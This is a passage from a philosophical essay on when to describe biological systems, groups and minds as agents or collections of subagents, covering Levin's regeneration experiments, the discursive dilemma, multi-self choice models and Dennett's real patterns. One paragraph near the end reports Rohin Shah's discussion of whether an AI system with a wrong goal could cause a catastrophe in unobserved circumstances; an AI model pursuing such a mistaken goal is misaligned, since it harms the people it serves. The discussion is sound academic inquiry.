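Other experiments from Levin's laboratory bear more directly on goals. A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. The researchers reasoned that if the tissue is working toward a certain body shape, it may store that shape somewhere, and they might be able to change the stored shape without altering the genes. They looked for it in the electrical signals between cells. According to Tufts University, where Levin works, all cells carry voltages and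 exchange electrical signals, and his group thinks collections of cells use these signals to coordinate how they grow.

The researchers soaked worm fragments for a few days in a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions. Some fragments grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut off both heads and left the middle piece in plain water, where it grew two heads again. They got the idea for the experiment from describing the worm as having a goal, because someone who thinks the worm regrows towards a target shape, as a thermostat heats a room to a set temperature, will look for a way to change the target.

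In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported a test with a different design, in which they disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had deformed faces, then measured those faces over the following months. The jaws and gill arches became largely normal in shape and position, and misplaced parts made movements that the same parts do not make in a healthy tadpole. If each part of the face had carried out a fixed list of movements, a jaw that began too far to one side should have ended up too far to one side.

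This closely resembles Dennett's imagined experiment with the mouse and the bar. The researchers put the parts of the face in the wrong place, and the description in terms of goals did better than the one in terms of movements. But it does not follow that the cells are the agents. We could say that the tadpole's body is aiming at a normal face, or that the jaw and each of its neighbours is aiming at a certain position relative to the others. The researchers suggested that the parts measure where they are relative to nearby organs. To distinguish these descriptions, someone could shift a whole group of neighbouring parts together, keeping their arrangement. If each part aims only at a position relative to its neighbours, the group should stay in the wrong place on the head. If the body is aiming at a normal face, the whole group should move back.

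### Is this only biochemistry in other words?

One objection is that Levin's vocabulary is too permissive. Thermostats have goals on his account, and even a clock has a place on the axis, so he can seem to have made everything an agent and left the word with nothing to distinguish. The axis partly answers this objection. A clock is at the bottom because nobody can change its behaviour with a signal or a reward, and a biologist who claims that a tissue is higher up has to produce the signal that works. Levin and Resnik (2026) defend goal-directedness in the same way in *Mind Everywhere*. They want to decide which systems have goals by testing them, rather than by relying on philosophers' commitments about what words such as "goal" may apply to, and they would answer Bennett and Hacker the same way.

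In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) treat an organism as searching a space of possible solutions to a problem, and suggest measuring its cognition by how efficiently it searches. This makes cognition a matter of degree and allows researchers to test claims about it. But an efficient search doesn't show that the organism itself ruled out the bad solutions. Natural selection may have eliminated them over millions of years and left the organism with a mechanism that goes straight to a good one, in which case the design stance would explain the efficiency.

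The other objection is that the vocabulary adds nothing even if it fits. When another freshwater animal, the hydra, is cut in half, the upper half grows a tail and the lower half grows a head. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), the philosopher J. T. Ismael argues that this happens without anything in either half knowing what is missing. The hydra's cells make chemicals that spread through its body in different concentrations, and the local concentration switches genes on or off in each cell. Someone who knows this can predict which end will grow the head without supposing that the lower half wants one.

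Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, accept that chemical, physical and electrical events carry out everything that cells do. Levin and Resnik argue that a mechanistic explanation often comes only after a discovery, while talk of goals helps people make it. The two-headed worms support this argument. We can now describe the result in terms of electrical signals, without mentioning goals, but the researchers had a reason to try the experiment because they thought the worm was aiming at something.

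That reply justifies using the vocabulary in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary is true. The electrician who protected his pump by thinking about what lightning wants also got good results. The tadpoles are better evidence. Nobody can yet use a deformed tadpole's molecules to calculate what its face will look like in three months, but anyone can predict that it will end up roughly normal, and check. Even if somebody later works out the mechanism, predicting from the goal will still be much quicker. The hydra is different because a short chemical explanation is already enough.

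### Coordination without a coordinator

More broadly, Ismael asks why people see a guiding intelligence behind behaviour that has none. She distinguishes self-organisation, in which order emerges from parts that each respond to their own surroundings, from self-governance, in which the system gathers information into one representation and uses it to guide its behaviour.

Termites are her simplest case of self-organisation. A colony builds elaborate structures and stores food for the winter, but each termite reacts only to its immediate surroundings, and none has a plan for the nest. Slime mould cells usually live separately. When food becomes scarce, they release a chemical called cAMP, and cells that detect it release more. The concentration forms a spiral, and each cell moves toward where it is highest. The cells gather at the centre and form a stalk with a cap. Together they produce the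 chemical field that directs each of them, although the gathering looks as if someone had organised it.

Ismael's example of self-governance is a ship that navigates by a map. Sailors take sightings and read instruments, and somebody plots the ship's position. The officers compare it with the destination, choose a direction and give orders for the sails and rudder. The ship moves, and the cycle starts again with new readings. Ismael supposes that no one aboard, including the captain, has a view of the whole. Each person follows a script for his own task. The information comes together only on the map, and the map could just as well be spread across a computer's memory.

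So even a centrally controlled system need not contain a central agent. The ship as a whole has a destination and can change course to reach it, but the map has no goals, and a sailor who reads a depth gauge need not know where the ship is going. Similarly, a person could steer by a single model of her situation without having a captain in her head. She can still govern herself without one, though Ismael thinks Dennett's comparison of people to termite colonies encourages the opposite conclusion.

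Ismael makes the distinction precise with what she calls a response function, which gives a system's response to each stimulus. In a self-organising system, this function is more or less fixed, or changes slowly through conditioning. A school of fish will do much the same thing tomorrow as today if it meets the same conditions. In a self-governing system, the function changes from moment to moment with the system's picture of its own position. For example, a ship may turn toward a lighthouse on the way out and away from it on the way home.

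This affects how we can influence a system. If I want someone to pack my suitcase, I can ask her, and she will coordinate her own hands. If a legislature wants a chain of shops to stop selling bullets, it can order the head office to stop and leave the rest to the managers. An ant colony has no central controller to instruct, so anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to alter conditions for many ants at once. But central control requires a system to collect and process a lot of information, so Ismael expects real systems to use it for only a small part of what they do. A person's heart, for example, can beat without central control.

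Ismael and Dennett draw different conclusions about the intentional stance. Dennett sees a continuum from amoebas to people, with no point at which talk of beliefs and goals stops being metaphorical. Ismael holds that such talk literally describes what goes on inside a self-governing system, because that system represents its goals and works out how to reach them. Applied to termites, she thinks, it is only a useful summary. One can accept her distinction between the two kinds of system without accepting her view of the word "literally". Whether a system steers by a map or by fixed responses matters a great deal for predicting whether it will cope with a situation it has never met, and Dennett's procedure for ascribing beliefs does not include checking this.

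The two-headed flatworm is hard to classify because it has a set point that experimenters can change, which is more than Ismael's account of the hydra provides for but less than deliberation. After the same cut in the same water, it grows a head where an ordinary worm grows a tail, so its response depends on something it has stored. The drug also produced an entire head without anyone specifying where an eye should go, which resembles giving an order to a central authority. But the worm changed only after days in a chemical bath, and then kept repeating its new response. That is closer to slow conditioning than to steering a ship, where the course can be chosen afresh.

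### Three judges and a contract

In the biological cases, it's unclear whether the parts are agents. We know that the people in a court or company are agents, but not whether the court or company itself is one. The obvious view is that when people say a court believes something, they mean that most of its judges believe it.

Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), explains why this can't always be right, using a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. The judges think as follows:

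| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but two think there was a contract, two think there was a breach, and two think the defendant is not liable. If the court adopted each majority view, it would contradict the law, which makes the defendant liable if there was a contract and he breached it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox. The same opinions can produce either verdict, depending on how the court votes. The defendant wins if it votes only on liability, and loses if it votes on contract and breach separately and then applies the law to the results.

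No voting rule can solve this problem if it must give every judge equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of views. Such a rule can depend only on how many judges support a proposition. If two supporters are enough, the court must accept the contract, the breach and the denial of liability, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, the court must reject the contract and accept its denial, which only Judge B supports. One supporter is then enough, so the court must also accept Judge C's view that the defendant is liable, which is inconsistent with denying the contract. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general theorem of this kind in 2002.

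Pettit calls the wider problem the discursive dilemma, because it affects any group that gives reasons for what it does. He imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to forgo it only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority. If a chairperson takes a vote on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, the group will adopt a plan that every member rejects.

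The problem can also build up over time. Suppose a town council votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to build a bridge. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending to pay for the bridge. Three different majorities may oppose the tax rise, favour the bridge and oppose the cuts, and the conflict may go unnoticed until the third vote. The council must then overrule one of these majorities, either by making the cuts or by reversing an earlier decision, such as the one to build the bridge.

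A group that lets these contradictions stand is as hard to predict from the intentional stance as a person with contradictory beliefs. It is also hard to deal with, since nobody can rely on what it says. Pettit argues that groups with purposes therefore tend to enforce consistency at the level of the group, even when that means departing from what their members think. He calls this collectivising reason, and concludes that groups which do it are intentional subjects with minds of their own, though he does not suppose that they have a collective consciousness.

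Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it puzzling that a group is supposed to become an agent by undertaking to reason collectively, when it seems that only an existing agent can undertake anything. Most likely, the members do the undertaking. Each of them can agree to treat earlier decisions as binding, and no group agent need exist until they have done so for a while.

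### Are group agents fictions?

The political philosopher Lars Moen accepts the discursive dilemma but rejects Pettit's conclusion. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), he appeals to Dennett's principle of parsimony, under which we should credit a system with no more mind than we need to understand its behaviour. If we can explain what a group does from its members' beliefs and desires, we don't need to attribute any to the group itself.

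Moen argues that we can, because the members know the rules and act accordingly. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge A cares more about letting the defendant off than about the law of contract. She thinks there was a contract, but if she votes that there was not, the majority on that question changes and the defendant wins. Judge B could do the same by denying the breach. If they vote honestly and the defendant loses, Moen infers that they cared more about getting a premise right than about the verdict. Whoever sets the agenda also has power, because she can decide whether the court votes on the premises. Moen sees all this as people using a procedure to get what they want, rather than as a group mind correcting its own beliefs, as Pettit does.

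Moen seems right that the procedure is not a mind. A rule for counting votes does not desire consistency, and the dilemma alone doesn't show that anything besides the judges thinks. But his argument proves less than he suggests. Even if three judges voted honestly, with no thought of strategy, we could explain their verdict from their opinions and the rule. List and Pettit agree that a group is nothing more than its members, suitably organised, so an explanation in terms of members will always exist in principle. The same is true of a person and her neurons. Moen replies that neurons are not strategic agents. That is true, but nobody disputed that the members of a group are agents, and the reply leaves open whether the group is one as well.

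This case resembles that of the Martians and the stockbroker. A supplier who wants to know whether a company will pay its bills can look at its contracts and past conduct. She doesn't need to know who is on the board, and her prediction may still hold if every director is replaced. Reaching the same prediction from each director's preferences would take much more work, which would have to be redone after the next election. Moen accepts that we can treat a group as an agent for such purposes, as a "theoretical fiction". But if an agent is a system whose behaviour we can usefully predict from its goals and information, then a group we can consistently predict in this way is an agent. Parsimony rules out the group agent only when describing the group is redundant, which it isn't for the supplier.

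A stronger argument comes from cases where the group-level prediction fails. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) describes a political party that votes on three questions: whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, whether the party should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether it should support cutting emissions. All the members believe that the gases cause warming, but two-thirds of them oppose cuts. They know that the votes on the first two questions will decide the third, so they vote that the gases do not cause warming. The party now denies something that all its members believe. An observer who treats the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence will wrongly predict that it affirms that the gases cause warming.

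A defender of the one-agent description could say that the party is engaged in wishful thinking. Both accounts then predict that it will deny warming as long as accepting it would commit the party to unwelcome policies. They differ if the voting rule changes. Suppose the party decides on the cuts by a direct vote, so that the vote on the science no longer affects the outcome. On the many-agent account, the members then have no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the party should start to accept the science. A wishful thinker would have the same motive for denial as before. This difference favours the many-agent description of the party. It also implies that a campaigner should work on the rules of procedure instead of sending the party more evidence.

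Moen concludes that we should stop treating groups as agents, but his example does not show how often members vote strategically. List and Pettit hope that groups can get honest votes by persuading members to care about the reasons for a decision, for instance where people earn esteem by voting with the whole group in mind. Moen calls this an idealisation. How often members vote strategically surely varies between groups. An appeal court whose judges publish their reasoning leaves less room for it than a party committee with a secret ballot, so the intentional stance should work better on the court. Moen also denies that a person who rejects unwelcome evidence contains subagents who vote strategically, so he would not extend the argument to her.

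### Agents at two levels

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment, has proposed a criterion that avoids choosing between the group and its members. A system is a composite agent, or in his terms a superagent made of subagents, if it is useful to take the intentional stance toward both the whole and its parts. A company meets the criterion. A crowd leaving a station doesn't, because each person has a destination but the crowd as a whole does not. A termite colony also fails. It may help to think of the colony as wanting a nest, but a termite that follows a fixed script is easier to predict from the design stance. A tadpole may be like the colony or like the company, depending on whether researchers find that they can predict its cells or organs better by attributing goals to them.

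The criterion is easy to satisfy if it only requires each description to be useful to somebody. A supplier can treat the company as an agent, and a manager can treat the sales staff as agents, without either of them needing both descriptions. We need both when the goals at one level concern the other. Suppose a company wants more orders by the end of the year and offers its staff a bonus for them. The staff want the bonus, so they persuade customers to place January's orders in December. When January's figures are low, the company changes the scheme. To predict the whole sequence, we have to know what the company wants from its staff and what the staff want from the company.

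Kulveit thinks nobody has a good mathematical theory of such systems. He wants one that represents the whole and the parts as the same kind of object, so that parts can have parts of their own. It should let different levels have different beliefs, and it should express goals that one level has about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Ordinary game theory starts from a given set of players and has no rule for when several of them amount to one. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people, treats the rules and the people as different kinds of thing. Kulveit finds more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, with predictions passing up and down between levels. He hopes for a theory that could even define what it means for a whole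 to be kind to its parts. He wants it partly for AI systems whose training has given them several objectives, but he thinks the same gap exists in the study of states, firms and individual people.

A response to his proposal includes a small model of how we can sometimes ascribe goals to individuals but not to the group they form. In the model, we can ascribe a goal to a choice if there are some beliefs and preferences on which that choice is better than every alternative. Two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. We can ascribe a goal to each player separately. For example, a player might toss because she loses if her opponent guesses her move, and she believes he would guess it if she simply picked a side. But if we treat the pair as one agent that controls both coins, tossing them gives each of the four combinations of heads and tails a one in four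 chance, so the value of tossing is the average value of the four combinations. At least one combination must be worth as much as that average or more. Whatever the pair wanted, it could therefore have done at least as well by choosing a side for each coin, so no goal explains why it tossed them. If both players show heads instead, we can ascribe a goal to each player and also to the pair.

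## Does dividing a system into agents add cost without new predictions?

The two players who toss coins rule out a one-agent description only if its goals have to concern how the coins land. If the pair can also want to toss coins for its own sake, then it should toss them. A defender of one-agent descriptions can make a similar move about almost any system, which leads to a serious objection to subagents. Dividing a person into a planner and a sleeper requires two sets of goals and a rule about who is in charge, instead of one set of goals. The objector says this adds no predictions beyond those of a single well-described agent. On this view, since we can add subagents freely and choose how they interact, the account can't turn out wrong, so its successes aren't evidence for it. It seems to explain something only because we find stories about agents so easy to follow.

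### One agent can always be made to fit

Stahl (2014), in *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, proves that one can interpret every well-defined rule of behaviour as optimisation. For example, given any committee of subagents, we can describe a single agent who values doing exactly what the committee does in each situation. The two descriptions are then behaviourally equivalent.

But this single agent is like Dennett's lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay where it is. We had to know what the committee would do before we could say what the agent wanted. A one-agent rival is interesting only if someone can state its goals without copying them from the multi-agent description. Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, makes a related complaint about economists who dismiss models of imperfectly rational people because a rational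 agent could have behaved in the same way. Using the example of a market where consumers reason badly, he argues that the rational substitutes tend to bring in "extra baggage", meaning further, unjustified assumptions. He would place a greater burden of proof on whoever offers the substitute.

Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, divides a person into parts. "Exiles" carry painful feelings, "managers" try to stop those feelings from arising, and "firefighters" act at once to end the pain if it breaks through, whatever the consequences. A critic replies that we can describe this without parts. People learn to do whatever keeps very painful experiences out of mind, such as denying what happened, seeking distraction or resolving to be so perfect that nobody will ever reject them again. A defender answers that the theory predicts people who fear disgrace and keep doing disgraceful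 things, because managers dread the loss of control that firefighters cause. The critic says that ordinary learning predicts this too, because a drink brings relief immediately and disgrace only later.

The critic seems right about that. But his own account of what the brain contains instead of parts is not equivalent to the therapy's. On his view, the brain has permanent machinery for punishing, protesting and signalling distress, and experience only changes when it switches on. A person could learn not to criticise herself, but the machinery for criticism could never do anything else. The therapy holds that a critical part can learn to step aside and serve as an adviser. Researchers could look for this difference, but it would be hard to distinguish a part that has taken on a new role from one that has become inactive while something else gives the advice.

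### A new subagent for every awkward fact

We can explain any action by saying that some part of the system wanted it. For example, if a man eats half a cake, stops, and later finishes it, we can say that one part of him wanted cake, another wanted to be thin, and a third hated waste.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) work out how many parts, each with its own ranking of the options, are needed to explain any pattern of choices. The person chooses one item from every possible menu drawn from a fixed list, and each choice only has to be the best according to one of the rankings. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking gives both choices, because adding frog's legs does not change whether chicken ranks above steak.

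Two rankings together fit a diner who orders steak from the full menu but chicken when frog's legs are not on it. Suppose one self likes steak best, then chicken, then frog's legs, and another likes frog's legs best, then chicken, then steak. The first self chooses from the full menu and orders steak, while the second chooses from the shorter menu and orders chicken because frog's legs are missing.

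But these same two selves would have fitted any choices the diner made from menus of two dishes. With three dishes, there are 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can produce only six of them, so any of the other 18 would show that the diner wasn't following a single ranking. Two suitably chosen rankings can fit any of the 24. Kalai and colleagues prove that one ranking fewer than the number of options is always enough, and that as the number of options grows, almost every pattern needs that many. They conclude that the more rankings an explanation uses, the less meaningful it is.

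They also discuss people who order the second-cheapest wine in a restaurant. If someone does this with every list drawn from the same sixteen wines, we need four selves, taking turns to choose, to explain the choices. It is much simpler to suppose that one person thinks the cheapest wine is undrinkable. When an account needs more and more subagents, we may have overlooked something a single agent believes.

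Letting the selves decide jointly instead of taking turns does not remove the problem. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically cannot derive any testable prediction unless she limits the number of selves. Their working paper *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008) had already shown that, for a class of combining rules, a finite number of selves can fit any pattern of choice. Under one extra assumption, Ambrus and Rozen find that at most five "reasons" are generally needed for every "mistake", which is roughly a departure from consistent choice. To learn something from a multi-agent description, researchers should therefore specify the number of subagents and what each one wants before looking at the behaviour.

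### Who decides which subagent wins?

The story about the diner's two selves also doesn't explain why the self that loves frog's legs takes charge exactly when there are none. Kalai and colleagues mention a better explanation from the economist Amartya Sen, that the diner infers something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. We can still describe the diner's choices with two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai and colleagues admit that much of this description's appeal comes from how simply we can say when each ranking applies.

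Describing the woman as a planner and a sleeper has the same weakness. We said the planner is in charge in the evening and the sleeper at dawn, but if she had got up at six, we would have said the planner was still in charge. Until somebody explains why the sleeper takes over, we can't say whether it would have done so if she had gone to bed at eight.

The number of subagents we need also depends on how they interact. Kalai and colleagues imagine a voter who arranges candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one from any odd-sized group. If there are a hundred possible candidates and only one self acts in each choice, their bounds imply that we need at least 41 selves, and perhaps as many as 91. But they suggest that two selves who want opposite things, and compromise on every choice, may explain the voter better.

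This complaint is weaker when we can observe the rule. Members of the political party that denied global warming knew how their votes would be counted, and anyone trying to predict what they would do under a different rule could know this too. Nobody has observed the rules by which parts of a mind settle their disagreements, so a theory of subagents has to include a hypothesis about those rules.

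### What the word "agent" brings with it

Someone who keeps putting off work may say that she suffers from procrastination. She may then speak of a part of her that procrastinates, and wonder what it fears and how it outwits her. She now treats a habit as something that feels and plans, although she has observed only the delays.

The critic of Internal Family Systems offers some evidence against describing inner voices as agents. He says people can often weaken a critical inner voice by imagining it saying the same words in a squeaky or seductive tone. He thinks this would make no sense if the voice belonged to an agent that wanted to criticise, so he takes the voice to be a triggered memory or habit. The argument is suggestive, but people can also stop another person's criticism from hurting them by finding that person ridiculous, even though that person is certainly an agent.

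Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, gives three conditions for describing part of a machine in mental terms. We must have a precise theory of the term that roughly matches its ordinary use, show that the part fits the theory, and show that the theory helps us analyse or design the machine. Otherwise, he says, we might as well label the part "F112" as "belief".

In Shoham's example, engineers working on a network of processors found themselves saying that processor A does not yet know that the network is working again, and that processor B knows this and so will not send its next message. They made this precise by saying that a processor knows something if it is true in every possible state of the whole network consistent with the processor's own state. Under this definition, a processor can know things without feeling or planning. The definition also implies that a processor knows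 everything that follows logically from what it knows. That is harmless when the consequences are easy to work out, but Shoham notes that it makes the definition useless for reasoning about some kinds of cryptography, which depend on calculations being too hard to do.

We can answer the complaint about the word "agent" in the same way, by defining the word and checking that the part meets the definition. Calling a part of a mind an agent in Dennett's sense doesn't imply that it feels anything, so a claim that the part is lonely would need more evidence.

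### Epicycles and new situations

A critic who once thought of himself as made up of subagents now compares them to epicycles, the small circles astronomers added to planets' orbits to match their apparent movements. He grants that subagents give correct predictions and are easy to work with, but denies that they are the simplest true account. He thinks of the mind as a box of gears, where each gear is a preference and some turn smoothly together while others grind. He sees a subagent as an actor's mask, which lets a person speak for some of her preferences as if they belonged to a separate person. He still finds the mask useful because it helps her consider preferences she would otherwise ignore.

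The comparison with epicycles is most convincing as a warning against adding parts. Enough selves can fit any set of choices, just as enough epicycles can reproduce almost any orbit. The comparison is less convincing as an argument that one agent is simpler, and its author admits that his gears become very complicated once he tries to apply them. A defender of subagents, who had written a small program to model a mind, thinks it can be simpler for each subagent to monitor its own need and send a signal when the need passes a threshold than for a central agent to check every need in turn. Neither of them measures how complicated the two descriptions are, though one can do so by comparing their description lengths.

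A description that has worked in the past may also fail in new circumstances, whether it has one agent or several. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem about the argument that an AI system with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe in circumstances nobody has yet observed. He objects that if having a goal only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system well so far, we need some further reason to expect it to keep doing so in those circumstances, such as how the system works inside or how it learned. One person replied that we can require a description in terms of goals to predict behavior in new situations as well as old ones, but accepted that finding such a description takes further assumptions about how the system works.

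Describing the woman as a planner and a sleeper fits what she did last night, but that alone doesn't give us a reason to expect the description to fit what she does on holiday. We would have a reason if something in her carried each goal from one situation to the next, and if we could inform, change or obstruct it separately from the rest of her.

### Four predictions that could fail

The arguments for and against subagents suggest four kinds of prediction that could distinguish a description with subagents from one without. The list combines points that different people have made for different purposes, and none of them proposes the whole list.

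Suppose a newspaper prints a daily advice column under the name Aunt Vera. One reader thinks Vera is a single writer who cares about both saving money and enjoying life, and always weighs them the same way. Another thinks two writers share the name, one thrifty and one pleasure-loving.

If a part of a system has its own goal, that goal should recur across unrelated tasks, as when a friend's advice on different subjects always keeps you in the same town. A reader who thinks an advice column has two writers, one of them thrifty, should find some columns about weddings, dogs and gardens that push the cheapest option even when nobody asked about money, and others on the same subjects that never do. If thrift appears only in answers to people in debt, the reader has added a second writer just to explain one kind of letter. If every column contains a little thrift, a single writer with two concerns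 is the better explanation. Recurrence alone is rather weak evidence for a second agent, because one person can be thrifty about everything.

One part may also act on information that the others lack, like the processor that hasn't been notified that the network is working. Suppose someone calls the newspaper to say that a savings bank recommended by Vera has closed. If there are two writers who never speak to each other, the one who took the call should stop recommending the bank while the other continues. The prediction fails if both kinds of column drop the bank on the same day. The reader could then suppose that the writers do talk, but he should have said so before seeing the result. A forgetful single writer might also go on recommending the bank, but she would be equally likely to do so in either kind of column. This test can't support the division into planner and sleeper as long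 as they share one memory.

Changing one part should alter only what that part contributes. Suppose the thrifty columns stop in August. If they have their own writer, who has gone on holiday, the pleasure-loving columns should continue as before. If those columns become more careful with money that month, it looks as if one writer has been balancing her advice over the week. The second reader again has to say in advance how his writers affect each other, because one might behave differently when her rival is away.

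Private information and selective change are mainly evidence that a system has separate parts, while recurrence is evidence of a goal. For example, removing a fuse may darken the kitchen and leave the other rooms lit. This is evidence that the kitchen is on a separate circuit, but not that its lights are an agent. A claim to have found a subagent needs evidence of both a separate part and a goal.

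Finally, the parts may produce deadlocks, vetoes or trades that no single fixed goal would produce. The essay *Why Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers whichever pizza she already has, pepperoni or mushroom, and so won't swap one for the other. She need not be making a mistake, but we can't describe her preferences by giving each topping a fixed value. Two subagents with different tastes would behave this way if each could veto a swap, but one person who dislikes change would too.

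Trades give a sharper test. Suppose Vera's two writers must agree on a list of summer recommendations. Replacing the campsite with a hotel is worth 3 points to the pleasure-lover and −2 to the thrifty writer. Replacing the wedding banquet with a picnic is worth 3 to the thrifty writer and −2 to the pleasure-lover. The writer who loses points will veto either change alone, but both writers will accept the two changes together, because each then gains 1 point. A single writer who gives each change a fixed value and adds the values could not behave like this, because if neither change is worth making, the two together aren't either. The two-writer account fails if Vera accepts either change alone or rejects the pair.

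A single writer who dislikes revising her list might also wait until she has two changes to make. To rule this out, we could propose two changes that both cost money. If they are pleasant enough, the single writer will accept them, but the thrifty writer will veto them however pleasant they are. One could still explain the list with a single writer by assuming that she values hotels only in summers with picnics, but Spiegler thinks people should have to justify that sort of extra assumption.

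### Convenience and existence

Even if none of these tests separates a multi-agent description from its best one-agent alternative, the multi-agent description may still be worth having because it makes calculation easier. Shoham says that engineers could in principle refer only to processors' states, not to what processors know. But their statements would become complicated and they would lose their intuitive grasp of the network, so in practice they found talk of knowledge invaluable.

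Defenders of subagents give the example of a robot that can bake biscuits, daydream or put its finger on a hot stove. One part votes for baking and another for the stove. A third part wants only to keep the finger off the stove, so at first it votes at random between baking and daydreaming. It gradually learns to vote for baking, which keeps the finger off the stove more reliably because the first part votes for it too. If we describe this as an alliance between the two parts, we can guess how the third will vote next time. Someone who ignored goals and calculated how each vote changed the third part's habits would reach the same prediction with more work.

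That is a good reason to talk about an alliance, but it does not show that the robot contains agents. How easy a description is to use depends partly on who is using it. People spend their lives predicting other people, so they find a story with characters easy to use even when it is false, as the electrician did with lightning. Incompatible descriptions can also be equally convenient. If one therapist finds it easiest to divide a client into three subagents and another finds it easiest to divide the same client into twelve, convenience can't show that both are right. The critic and the defender of Internal Family Systems both hold that whether the therapy helps people is a separate question from whether it describes them accurately.

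Someone who says that the subagents exist makes a stronger claim, because she has to expect at least some of the four predictions to come true. This distinction still holds under Dennett's test for real patterns, which favours short descriptions, because a short description is not always an easy one. A story about two characters may be easy for a person to follow and still take more bits to state than a plain list of what the system does.

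## How can a one-agent description be compared with a many-agent one?

We can compare a one-agent description with a two-agent one by adding the number of bits needed to state each description to the number needed to list everything it gets wrong. Dennett used this kind of calculation in *Real Patterns* to say when a pattern exists. Computer scientists have since used a very similar method to calculate how likely a thing is to be an agent, and one could extend their method to count agents.

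### Patterns with mistakes in them

Dennett starts from six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program printed them all in rows of ninety, with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also printed some dots in the wrong color at random, from 1% of them in the cleanest picture to 50% in the worst. The bars are easy to see in the cleanest picture but invisible in the worst.

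Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to a friend. We can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is usually shorter. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The cost of the exceptions depends on how common they are. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, an efficient code needs on average

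−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot to say which ones are wrong. When 1% of the dots are wrong, this comes to about 73 bits for the whole picture, so describing the bars saves a great deal. When 25% are wrong it comes to about 730 bits, which is still a saving if we can describe the bars in a few dozen. When half are wrong it comes to 900, and the description of the bars is wasted. A pattern can therefore be real although it is wrong about a quarter of the data. This suits the intentional stance, since nobody expects to predict a person correctly every time.

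The most economical description of a system with very many parts may have only one agent in it. Dennett's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders that run into them. In principle, someone could build a computer out of such pieces and program it to play chess. An observer who knew only the rule for cells could predict the next chess move perfectly, but she would have to work out the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. If she recognised the system as a chess player, she could just look for the best move. She would gain nothing by treating the gliders and eaters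 as agents too, because the rule for cells already explains everything they do.

### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a picture of bars. Jones bets that the dot will fit the bars, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his bets are easy to work out and so he can place more of them. Dennett says both patterns are real, and doesn't side with either gambler.

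Counting bits would often be enough to choose between two descriptions. Over 900 dots, it takes about 823 bits to specify Jones's mistakes and about 258 to specify Brown's, so Brown has the shorter description unless his pattern takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's. But the count leaves out how long it takes to work out a bet, which is what Jones cares about.

The same thing can happen when two people interpret a third. Suppose Jones thinks of Ella as one person with changeable tastes, and Brown thinks of her as two subagents. They usually make the same predictions. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve. Dennett argues that two interpretations could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to show which one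 describes what the person really believes. An interpretation still fails, in his view, when its defender has to invent a far-fetched story for every awkward case, and each of these stories also adds bits to the description.

Philosophers have tried to improve on Dennett's test. Martínez and a colleague derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given some other information. This suggests asking how many bits we save by adding a second agent when we already have the best one-agent description.

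*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's reason for calling such patterns real. The chess example already shows one difficulty. Nobody could reconstruct trillions of cells from a chess move, so the description of the chess player compresses the moves, not the cells. Before we compare two descriptions, we have to specify the data that both must account for.

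### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They set the design stance aside and compare two classes of hypothesis about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device hypothesis states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis states a goal, and we have to work out which outputs would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes.

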